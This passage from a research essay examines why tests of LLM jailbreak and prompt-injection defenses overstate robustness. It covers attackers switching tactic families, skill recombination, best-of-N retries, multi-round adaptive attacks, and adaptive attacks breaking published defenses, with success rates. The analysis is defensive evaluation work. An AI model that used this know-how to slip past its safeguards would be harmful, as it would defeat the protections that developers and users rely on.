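The bound is valid only if the next family is like another draw from the pool that produced the first ten. The weakest common way to express this is exchangeability. Let $z_i$ be 1 if family $i$ breaks the defense and 0 if not. The families are exchangeable if

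$$\Pr(z_1,\dots,z_{11})=\Pr(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(11)})$$

for every reordering $\sigma$. In other words, the order in which the families appeared carries no information about which ones work. If that is true, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the only one that breaks the defense. The chance that the first ten fail and the eleventh succeeds is therefore at most 1 in 11, or 9%. This figure applies before anyone runs the test, whereas the 26% is an upper limit on the risk after ten families have failed.

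Exchangeability doesn't require attack families to be equally effective, just as Allcott's condition for many sites doesn't require equal effects. But attack families probably violate exchangeability in several ways. The defender may have read about the held-out families while designing the defense, even if they weren't in the training data. The families may also be closely related, so that ten of them amount to perhaps three or four independent tests. And new models make new attacks possible. For example, an encoded request works only on a model that can decode it.

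In the data from Piet and colleagues, the detector's miss rate kept rising, which is direct evidence that early and late jailbreaks aren't exchangeable. Attackers invent new methods partly because defenders block the old ones, so the families that appear after a release are selected for working against current defenses. The 26% is therefore too low, and the test doesn't show by how much.

### Are new jailbreaks made from old parts?

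The number of distinct attack families will always be small, but new attacks may share smaller parts with old ones. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks largely recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier attacks. If they are right, a test that omits a family can still include every skill that family uses, so external overlap would hold for skills even though it fails for families.

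To examine this, they analyzed 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills that the attacks used and compressed them into a sparse dictionary of basic skills, and language models wrote a readable description of each entry. Sparse dictionary methods in general approximate an item $x$ as a combination of entries $d_k$,

$$x\approx\sum_k \alpha_k d_k,$$

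where most of the weights $\alpha_k$ are zero. An attack with a good approximation is one that a few dictionary entries can largely account for.

Dabas and colleagues found that a few earlier skills could explain unseen attacks well, and that the explanation kept improving as their dictionary covered more skills. Training models on varied combinations of skills instead of individual attacks substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, and the models still refused few harmless requests. Covering more skills mattered more than adding data. Similarly, Akhi found that a prompt injection classifier trained on a quarter of the data did as well on unseen types as one trained on all of it (76.2% and 75.5%), while 24 examples of the missing types made a large difference.

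The improvement in training supports the hypothesis more strongly than the improvement in explanation does. Adding entries to a dictionary can't make the best available approximation worse, so explanatory power would have increased somewhat whatever the attacks were like. The attacks also come from researchers who read and build on each other's papers, so one would expect them to recombine existing methods. Criminals or hobbyists who never publish may use methods with less in common.

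Even if every new attack is a combination of known skills, a defense that stops each skill alone may not stop them together. A filter could detect role-play and encoded text separately, yet miss an encoded request inside a role-play. There are too many combinations to test them all. With 21 skills, there are 210 pairs and 1,330 sets of three. So a developer who uses results on known skills to predict how a defense will handle new attacks must also assume that its success against a combination depends on the skills involved in a way that can be learned from the tested combinations.

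#### What would count as a new skill

Broad dictionary entries can easily make the hypothesis unfalsifiable. An entry such as "hide the purpose of the request" would describe nearly every jailbreak and barely help a defender. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers could freeze the dictionary before new attacks appear, limit how many entries may describe an attack, and set a maximum error for that description. An attack that exceeds the maximum error would count as containing a skill outside the dictionary. The share of new attacks that exceed it would estimate how often the dictionary fails.

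But the error depends on how the researchers turn attacks into numbers, and a method developed without examples of a new trick might place it close to an old one. A more practical test would use the defense itself. If a model trained on many combinations resists most new combinations of known skills but keeps failing against one attack, that attack contains something the dictionary doesn't capture, even if the descriptions seem to fit it well.

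Automated search attacks probably would have been such a case. They add computed strings of characters that look like gibberish to a person. A dictionary built only from the human-written role-plays of early 2023 would have had no useful entry for them. Piet and colleagues left these attacks out of their main data and note that they differ substantially from the jailbreaks in it. They therefore built a second detector that ignores how a prompt looks. It swaps in other harmful requests and checks whether the suspected jailbreak still gets harmful answers. This detector was less accurate than the first on ordinary jailbreaks but better at finding automated search attacks.

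### Other defenses tested on unfamiliar attacks

Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*. They studied 13 attack methods and listed 21 basic operations, such as substituting words, translating a request or nesting one scenario inside another. They trained a model to reason through a prompt, identifying its operations and hidden purpose. In a second stage of training, they gave the model a bonus for proposing operations that weren't on the list.

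The next table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Of the seven attacks, the list largely covers three, and Pu and colleagues classify the other four as unseen.

| Defense | Success of covered attacks | Success of "unseen" attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 92% |
| Safety reminder | 40% | 62% |
| R2D (trained safety reasoning) | 7% | 29% |
| SafeDecoding (safer choice of words) | 4% | 10% |
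| Pu and colleagues' defense | 0.7% | 4.2% |

Every defense did worse against the unseen attacks, but the undefended model did too, so part of the difference is that these attacks are stronger. The new defense let through only about one in twenty of the unseen attacks that would have succeeded without it. A judge counted only the most harmful and complete replies as successes, which lowers all the success rates.

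The word "unseen" also overstates how new the attacks are. Pu and colleagues describe all four as published in 2025, but one dates from October 2024. That attack flips text, which is similar to the text reversal among the 21 operations. Yet it got past the defense more often than the other three on all three models in the study, so having a similar operation on the list evidently didn't guarantee better protection.

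Generalization was weaker when Pu and colleagues trained on operations from only two or three attacks. Operations from a scenario-nesting attack and a code-based attack prepared the model well for other methods, while those from an automated rewriting attack and the text-flipping attack helped much less. Pu and colleagues suspect that the defense extends to attacks whose operations are similar in meaning to those used in training. If so, a good result on four new attacks is evidence only about other attacks that resemble the training set about as closely as those four do.

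*Steering Beyond the Support* describes a defense trained without any examples of jailbreaks. The method takes a model's internal activations as the model refuses a harmful request, and pushes them in various directions to simulate what a jailbreak might do. It then trains a mechanism that moves these simulated states back toward refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. Across three models and six well-known families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. All six families count as held out, which makes this a cleaner test than the one by Pu and colleagues. But the defense's designers knew about these families, and six is a small sample. The defense also depends on overlap, because real jailbreaks must produce activations similar to the simulated ones. The researchers checked this for jailbreaks they had, and found that the simulations covered more of the relevant activations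 as training went on.

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable results. Its defense strengthens or weakens the output of selected attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. The defense was trained on only 120 prompts, half of them harmful, and tested on nine attacks, six of which were not in its training data. On four open models, it rejected 97% to 100% of harmful prompts, compared with 43% to 87% without a defense. These figures pool the six new attacks with the other three. ASGuard, a competing defense in the same tests, was much less consistent, raising the rejection rate from 43% to 98% on one model but only from 62% to 63% on another. A defense that generalizes across attacks on one model may therefore barely help on another.

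### Whether the attackers could adapt

Holding an attack out of training tests a defense against something new to it, but not necessarily against an attacker who knows about the defense. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers are unaware of the detector or don't try to evade it. Fomin warns that a classifier whose performance drops only slightly on held-out datasets could still fail against attacks designed to get around it. The six attack families in *Steering Beyond the Support* are all established attacks.

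Pu and colleagues included an attack that normally rewrites its prompt after reading the model's replies. But it was one of the covered attacks, and it succeeded at most 30% of the time even on the undefended models. Obidov and colleagues assume a stronger attacker who knows all the model's parameters, but knowing the underlying model helps an attacker less than practicing against the defended version.

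An attacker who can practice can also try several new families before choosing one. Suppose each family has a 10% chance of breaking a defense, well within the 26% bound, and the chances are independent. An attacker who tries ten would have a 65% chance of finding at least one that works, and could then use it for every attack.

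## How attackers change tactics in response to a defense

When a developer blocks one family of tactics, some attackers who used it will switch to another, so logs from before the change can't show the mix of attacks after it. Economists had the same problem when they used data on people's behavior under one government policy to predict the effects of another.

### The Lucas critique

The best-known statement of the problem is by the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasters at the time described the economy with equations of the form

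$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,b,e_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ includes government policy, $e_t$ is a random shock and $b$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, they changed $x_t$ and left $b$ alone. Lucas objected that $b$ summarizes people's decisions, such as how much to save or invest, and that these depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes $b$ too. He proposed treating it as a function $b(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the policy rule, and estimating that function instead.

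His most famous example concerns inflation. Past data seemed to show that higher inflation went with higher output, and some economists concluded that permanent inflation would bring a permanent boom. In Lucas's model, firms see the price of their own product before they know how much prices have risen in general. If inflation is higher than they expected, they partly mistake it for stronger demand and produce more:

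$$\text{output}=\text{trend}+a\,(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation}).$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%, and an economist with many such years of data would find a stable relation between inflation and output. But if the government keeps inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4%, and output returns to its trend.

Ignoring how people respond to a policy can also make it look less effective than it is. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit might have several times the effect implied by the standard estimates, once the model included businesses' expectations of future credits.

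None of the economists in this section wrote about jailbreaks, so applying their ideas to attackers goes beyond their work. The share of attacks in each tactic family is like Lucas's $b$ because it results from attackers' decisions, which depend on the defense. A developer who measures the shares under an old defense and uses them to forecast results under a new one makes the mistake Lucas described.

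Lucas accepted that the mistake rarely matters for short-term forecasts, since people mostly adapt slowly. The models of his day had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation, but not the worse trade-off that followed. Likewise, a low attack success rate in the first week after a developer's patch may not last.

Lucas's practical advice is harder to apply to jailbreak defenses. He argued that governments should announce clear rules, because people's responses are predictable only when they and the forecaster understand the policy in the same way. A developer who explains exactly how a filter works, however, gives attackers useful information. Keeping the filter secret may delay their response, but by Lucas's reasoning it also makes that response harder to forecast.

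### Quantities that a new defense might leave unchanged

Lucas credited part of his argument to Jacob Marschak, who had asked in 1953 how to predict the effect of a policy nobody had tried. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, explains Marschak's answer with a sales tax. Suppose a government introduces a 20% tax where there has never been one. If sellers charge $10, buyers now pay $12. If the price has reached $12 before for other reasons, the amount people bought then shows how much they would buy now. An economist who also knows how sellers respond to prices can work out the new market price.

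The method requires a relation that the tax doesn't alter, here the link between the price people pay and the amount they buy. It also requires expressing the new policy as a kind of change that has happened before. Heckman points out that if a government introduced random taxes into an economy that had never had such uncertainty, past data might contain nothing comparable, which would make it impossible to forecast the effect from them.

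In 1962, Leonid Hurwicz made the idea of an unchanging relation more exact. He called a relation structural if it stays the same under a particular class of policies, even if it changes under others (Heckman, 2010, *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*). For example, the time needed to write a role-play prompt may stay the same when a developer changes a filter but fall sharply when a new model that can write such prompts comes out.

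For attackers, the candidates are their goals, skills, budgets and costs. Suppose that an attacker values a success at $v$, that family $t$ succeeds with probability $r_t(d)$ against defense $d$, and that each attempt costs the attacker $c_t$ in time and money. A simple model has the attacker choose the family with the highest value of

$$v\,r_t(d)-c_t,$$

or give up if every value is negative. A new defense changes $r_t(d)$, and the attacker's choice may change even though $v$ and $c_t$ do not.

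Suppose an attacker values a successful jailbreak at $100. Persuasion works 20% of the time and costs $5 per attempt, so each attempt gains the attacker $15 on average. A second tactic works 15% of the time and costs $8 per attempt, for an average gain of $7. If a patch cuts persuasion's success rate to 2%, each persuasion attempt loses $3 on average, and the attacker switches to the second tactic. If the second tactic cost $20 per attempt instead, it would lose $5 on average, and the attacker would give up.

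A developer may not need to know $v$ and $c_t$ separately. Many policy questions require only some combination of the unchanging quantities, which is often easier to estimate. Heckman calls this principle Marschak's Maxim. In his example, economists who know how students respond to tuition can predict how students would respond to an equal change in the expected financial return to college, even if that return has never varied. Similarly, the patch above costs the attacker $18 per attempt in lost successes, the same as an $18 rise in the cost of persuasion. So data on how attackers reacted when accounts became more expensive could help predict how they would react to the patch.

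These quantities may not be stable either. In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, a review of work in the tradition of Marschak and Hurwicz, Rust warns that there may be no parameters that stay the same under every policy. Attacks take less effort once someone posts a working prompt, and attackers become more skilled as they practice against the defense. Their goals may also change, because a defense becomes a more prestigious target when it is famous. Heckman wrote in 1999 that economic data had yielded few stable parameters of this kind, and they are probably harder to find for attackers, who try to hide from the people studying them, unlike most people economists study.

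### What a patch achieves if attackers switch

The three-family example shows how large the error can be. Its target mix was 20% role-play, 20% encoding and 60% gradual persuasion, and the overall success rate was 12.6%. Suppose the developer patches the defense so that persuasion succeeds 2% of the time instead of 20%. With the old shares, the forecast is

$$0.2\times1\%+0.2\times2\%+0.6\times2\%=1.8\%.$$

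Now suppose that everyone who used persuasion moves to a new family that succeeds 15% of the time. The actual rate is

$$0.2\times1\%+0.2\times2\%+0.6\times15\%=9.6\%.$$

The patch worked against persuasion as designed, but the overall rate fell by only 3 points instead of the expected 10.8. Switching from a blocked tactic to another is called displacement. If a share $q$ of the persuasion attempts switches, the overall rate is $(1.8+7.8q)\%$, or 5.7% when half of them switch.

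| What persuasion users do after the patch | Success rate | Successes per 100 former attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using persuasion | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| Half move to the new family | 5.7% | 5.7 |
| All move to the new family | 9.6% | 9.6 |
| All give up | 1.5% | 0.6 |

The success rate understates a defense's benefit when attackers give up. The rate in the last row is barely lower than in the first, but attackers make only 40 attempts for every 100 they made before, so the number of successes falls by two-thirds.

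The patch can still help when attackers switch to a new family of attacks. If they already knew about that family, and it took no more effort than persuasion, they presumably preferred persuasion because it worked better, so forcing them to switch helps the developer. This argument fails if the patch prompts attackers to look for a family they hadn't known about. If they found one with a 30% success rate, the overall rate would rise to 18.6%, higher than before the patch.

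### Building a filter that people will try to get around

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a related problem, in which people change what a classifier sees to get a better result. It describes the problem as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a classifier. The Contestant, who knows the classifier, may change an input before submitting it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The Jury wants to classify the original input correctly despite any change.

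The Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so changing a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. The best response is to make the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance, but only if it costs less than 2. In one example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents can then raise that number by buying books that nobody reads.

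The Jury can allow for this in advance. Suppose that homes with more than 100 books really do predict success and that each book costs 0.05 in the same units as the payoffs. Parents would buy up to 39 books to get their child accepted, so the school could set its threshold at 140. Reaching it would be worthwhile for a family with 101 books but not for one with 100 or fewer. But some families who deserved acceptance anyway would now have to buy books too. Similarly, a stricter jailbreak filter may force people with harmless requests to rephrase them.

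Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy if the cost of changing an input has a simple form, roughly the new input's value minus the old one's. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a local optimum is at least as hard as every problem in PLS, a class of local-search problems with no known efficient general solution. These are worst-case results, but they suggest that a developer can't count on calculating the best defense even with full knowledge of attackers' costs.

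The model supports basing a filter on features that attackers can't easily change. Hardt and colleagues give the example of spam that links to malware. The spammer could get past a filter by removing the link, but the message would then no longer serve its purpose. In a jailbreak, the attacker can easily change the pretext but still needs the dangerous information in the reply. Because every tactic has to produce that information, switching tactics should help attackers less against a filter on replies than against one that recognizes a particular role-play.

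### Defenses that shape their own test data

Performative prediction is a more general theory, which covers any case where using a model changes the data it will face. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Performative Prediction*, write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using that model. They call $D(\cdot)$ the distribution map. The quantity to minimize is the performative risk,

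$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$. If $z$ is an attack and the loss is 1 when it succeeds, the performative risk is the success rate after attackers have responded. A practical loss would also count harmless requests that the defense blocks, since otherwise the best defense would be to refuse everything.

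A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also titled *Performative Prediction*, splits the risk into two parts. If $\phi$ is the old model and $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D)$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ on distribution $D$, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))+\big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))\big].$$

Ordinary learning reduces the first part, which is the only part that ordinary evaluation measures. The second part, in brackets, is the effect of moving the data to a new distribution, which they call steering. In the patch example, when every attacker who uses persuasion switches tactics, the first part is 1.8% and the second adds 7.8 percentage points.

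#### Stable and optimal defenses

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. The two can differ, as in this invented example with two tactic families and attackers who always choose the one that works better:

| Defense | Success of family A | Success of family B | Attackers' response | Resulting rate |
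|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 2% | 20% | All use B | 20% |
| Trained on B | 20% | 2% | All use A | 20% |
| Trained on both | 12% | 12% | Half use each | 12% |

A developer who starts with the defense trained on A will collect only attacks from B and retrain on those. The collected attacks succeed against the retrained defense only 2% of the time, but attackers return to A and succeed 20% of the time again. This can repeat indefinitely, and each time the developer will expect a 2% success rate when the real rate is 20%.

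None of the three defenses is stable, not even the optimal one, which is trained on both families. Attacks against it are split evenly between the families, and on that mix the defense trained on A would score 11%, slightly better than the optimal defense's 12%. A developer who followed the data would switch to the defense trained on A, and its score would worsen to 20% once attackers adapted.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that developers can check whether a model is stable by looking for another model that does better on the data they already have. They can't check whether it is optimal this way, because data collected under one model don't generally show what would happen under another. The survey compares stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A defense can be stable, and look like the best available on every attack in the logs, even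 though a different defense would have led to fewer successful attacks.

#### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions. The main one limits how strongly the data respond to the model. The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two models,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert .$$

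The quantity on the left is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. So a small change in the model must produce only a small change in the data.

The other two conditions concern the loss. It must curve upward around its minimum by at least a fixed amount $\gamma$, a property called strong convexity, so that each round of training has one clear best answer. And its gradient, which tells the training process how to adjust the model, must change by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the data. If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and after $k$ rounds the remaining distance to it is at most

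$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k$$

times the starting distance. With a ratio of 0.5, five rounds remove at least 97% of the distance. With a ratio of 0.9, the guarantee is only 41%. At 1 or above, the theorem guarantees nothing, and Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can also fail to converge if either condition on the loss is missing.

Attackers could easily violate the sensitivity condition. A small change to a filter can stop a popular jailbreak completely, and everyone who copied it then has to switch to another attack at the same time. In the example with two families, making the balanced defense even slightly better against A would make every attacker switch to B. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, so it doesn't apply directly to safety training.

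The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains, the environment reacts to every model as if it were the first one anyone had used. But if a developer returned to last year's defense, real attackers would still know the methods they had found against it, so the same $\theta$ would produce a different distribution than it did before. The paper also discusses extensions in which earlier models affect the response.

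The speed at which each side adapts also matters. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies people who adapt gradually, whereas most earlier work assumed that they respond fully as soon as the model changes. With gradual adaptation, the decision-maker can choose how quickly to update the model. A decision-maker who simply reacts to new data ends up at the equilibrium in which the other side leads. Similarly, a developer who always retrains on the latest jailbreak attacks may be letting attackers decide what the defense becomes.

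#### Publishing a success rate

A published forecast can change behavior too. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one possible forecast will still come true after it is published, as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

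Suppose that a lower published success rate attracts more skilled attackers, who want the prestige of breaking a strong defense. If publishing a rate of $p$ leads to an actual rate of $10\%-0.5p$, a developer who publishes 2% will get 9%, but one who publishes 6.7% will be right. If the actual rate doesn't vary continuously with the published one, there may be no accurate rate to publish. For example, if skilled attackers ignore every defense with a published rate of 5% or more and all attack any defense below that, the actual rate might be 3% when they stay away and 9% when they attack, so no published rate would be accurate.

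### A simulated jailbreak filter

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) applies this approach directly to jailbreaks. Its filter represents each prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses a flat boundary to separate harmless prompts from malicious ones. Such a filter is fast enough to be the first layer of a larger defense.

In each round of the simulation, attackers see the current filter and change their prompts, trading off evasion against staying close to what they originally wanted to ask. The developer then collects a sample of the new prompts and fits the simplest filter that classifies all of them correctly with a safety margin. The sample grows slowly from round to round, which reduces random errors.

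Zhu and Han report that the malicious prompts changed noticeably after the first round, and that the filter and the prompts then stabilized. They also prove that the procedure converges to a unique solution under certain conditions, which require the defense to have only a weak effect on the mix of attacks, as in the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues.

The result is weak evidence about real filters. Zhu and Han don't report how often attacks succeeded at the stable point, so we can't tell whether the resulting filter was good. Their formula for the attackers' response also seems to have the wrong sign. It increases the margin by which the filter classifies a malicious prompt correctly, so adapting makes the prompt easier to block. For example, if the filter requires a margin of 1 and adapting changes the margin by 0.4, the formula would move a malicious prompt from 0.8 to 1.2, which meets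 the requirement. An attacker trying to evade the filter would lower the margin to 0.4. If the simulation used the formula as printed, its convergence is little evidence of what happens when attackers try to get through.

### How many attackers switch

The three-family example already includes attackers who are not strategic, who may be most of the people who misuse a chatbot. They may paste in a prompt from a website and lose interest if it fails. In the example, 40% of attacks use tactics that succeed only 1% or 2% of the time. An attacker who valued success highly and could use persuasion wouldn't choose those tactics.

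Switching may not be worth it even for attackers who respond to incentives. Suppose that learning the new family takes $50 worth of time and that a success is worth $10. After the patch, the new family succeeds 13 percentage points more often than persuasion, which is worth $1.30 per attempt if the two cost the same to use. The attacker needs at least 39 attempts to recover the $50. Someone who plans only five attempts will stay with persuasion or give up.

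But a minority of persistent attackers can account for much of the displacement. Suppose the most active 10% of persuasion users make half of all persuasion attempts. If only they switch tactics, the overall success rate is still 5.7%, three times the forecast. Developers should therefore estimate the share of attempts that will switch to another tactic, rather than the share of people.

Evidence from economics doesn't settle how large such responses usually are. Lucas suggested that changes in people's expectations explained why the estimates in economic models kept drifting. Heckman judged the evidence that policy changes had altered those estimates "at best mixed", but noted that the supply shocks of the 1970s had definitely altered them. So a forecast can fail because the world changed for other reasons, even if hardly anyone responded to the policy.

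Hardt and colleagues tested their method on real review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, the experiment used a model of spammers' costs to simulate their responses, so it doesn't show how many real spammers would have adapted. Data on jailbreaks raise the same difficulty.

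The jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected from 2023 changed over time, and their detector missed more of them as the months passed. But the detector wasn't protecting the chatbots under attack, so the attackers can't have been responding to it. They may have been responding to other defenses, or simply inventing new methods. Similarly, a developer who sees new tactics after a patch would need to know whether they also appeared on similar systems without the patch before concluding that the patch made attackers switch tactics.

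## What happens when attackers search for weaknesses in one defense

Attackers who meet a new defense can keep using the same family of tactics and try variations until one works. The mix of families then stays the same, but the success rate within that family rises, which reweighting can't correct.

### The mean and the maximum

A tester who runs many attacks from one family measures their average success rate. An attacker who tries the same attacks doesn't care about the average and will keep the best one. If $r(a_i)$ is the chance that attack $a_i$ succeeds, the tester estimates

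$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(a_i),\qquad\text{while the attacker looks for}\qquad \max_{i\le n} r(a_i).$$

As $n$ grows, the average settles down, but the maximum can only stay the same or rise.

Suppose that in a family of attacks, one variant in 100 works 80% of the time and the others never work. The average success rate is 0.8%. An attacker who tries 300 random variants once each has a 91% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse the variant that worked and succeed 80% of the time, a hundred times the average rate. If that variant is a universal jailbreak, the attacker and anyone they share it with can use it on other requests without repeating the search.

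The mean is close to the maximum when all the attacks in a family work about equally well, but often some work better than others, as Maple, Kumar and Tapwal found with the 36 configurations of their encoding attack.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who never finds a reliable variant can still succeed by trying many times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.5\%$ and $n=500$, that chance is 92%.

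Real attempts aren't independent, which usually lowers this figure. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over requests, where one request in ten has a 5% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have none. After 500 attempts at each request, the attacker will have succeeded on almost all the vulnerable requests and none of the others, which is about 10% of all requests rather than 92%.

Gray Swan saw a similar pattern when it tested prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100, presumably because attacks succeed early on the easy cases and the hard ones remain.

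Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this observation into a forecasting method. They give each request its own fixed chance of success per attempt and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is then roughly

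$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. If every request had the same $p$, the survivors would shrink exponentially. Here they shrink much more slowly, by the same factor for each tenfold increase in attempts. With $\alpha=0.3$, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the number of surviving requests.

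They tested the method with three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 requests from HarmBench. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points. The simpler method's predictions were never too high and usually too low, because it assigns no chance of success to a request that failed in all 100 attempts.

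Feng and colleagues also found that the attack that works better on the first attempt may not work better over many attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse at first than one that uses a specially trained model, but overtook it by the 15th attempt. By the 1,000th, the letter-altering attack had succeeded on 93% of requests, against 75% for the other. A defense tested with one attempt per request could look safest against the very attack that someone able to make many attempts would choose.

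The method predicts what happens when someone repeats the same attack without learning anything. Attackers who read the replies can do better.

### The same scenarios with more rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of what attackers gain from extra rounds. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an AI agent does a job, such as reviewing a paper or drafting replies to support tickets, while an attacker controls part of what the agent reads. Most scenarios test prompt injection or leaks of private data rather than jailbreaks.

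Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each played both attacker and defender. Every pairing fought five battles per scenario, 945 in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies, while the defender began each round with no memory of the previous ones. The researchers then scored the same transcripts as if the battles had stopped earlier, so nothing differs between the rows of this table except the number of rounds:

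| Rounds allowed | Attacks on Opus 4.6 | Attacks on GPT-5.4 | Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have found three successes in 945 battles, while the full test found 108. The overall success rate was still rising at the end, so the rate in the last row isn't the maximum.

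If each attempt had succeeded independently at the first-round rate, attackers would have won about 5% of battles by round 15, but they won 11.4%. This is weak evidence that feedback helped, because the first-round rate is based on only three successes. A separate experiment on three of the scenarios provides stronger evidence. With a limit of 15 attempts per battle, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who could see neither won none of 36. But the second group also had no way to avoid repeating earlier attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from reading the replies.

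Bayoumi and colleagues found the opposite on Qwen2.5-7B, where most of the gain came from trying again. The targets may explain the difference. Against a weak model, many blind attempts succeed, so repetition is enough. When first attempts almost never work, an attacker has more to gain from learning why they failed.

AI4I's updated study of newer Claude models gives some reason to doubt that long searches matter. It tested 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Static attacks that disguise the text succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. An automated search that adapts to the replies succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. About half of the apparent successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, and AI4I concludes that extra steps help an attacker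 little. But each step could include several prompts, and the search went only three steps deep, so it couldn't have revealed a weakness that takes ten steps to find.

Some attacks succeeded without feedback. A single persuasive rewording, with no search, succeeded 7.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, nearly as often as the full search, but only 0.4% of the time against Fable 5. A test without search would therefore have found most of the problem in Fable 5.1 but missed most of it in Fable 5.

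#### Why saved attacks make a weak test

Developers could try to avoid a new search by saving the attacks that worked and using them to test the next defense. Jain and colleagues tried something similar by replaying the attacker's exact messages from 62 battles the attacker had won. The messages worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. Messages first used against GPT-5.4 were an exception, succeeding against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

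When attackers search for weaknesses in one defense, they find attacks tailored to that defense. Many of these attacks stop working when the defense changes, so the new defense can score well against them even if a new search would break it. The old attacks are still worth running, because a defense that fails against them clearly has a problem.

### Twelve published defenses under adaptive attack

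Well before chatbots were common, researchers were trying to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Nasr and colleagues recount that researchers kept publishing defenses at leading conferences, and others kept breaking them with variants of simple, known attacks. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't help for long. Searching for new alterations throughout training did make classifiers robust, but only against the kinds of alteration included in the search.

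Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models has repeated the mistake. They released their study of twelve defenses in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, using static attacks or general-purpose searches that were not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks using language models, reinforcement learning (in which an attacking model is trained on its own successes), calculations from the defended model's parameters, and human attackers.

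| Kind of defense | Defenses | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
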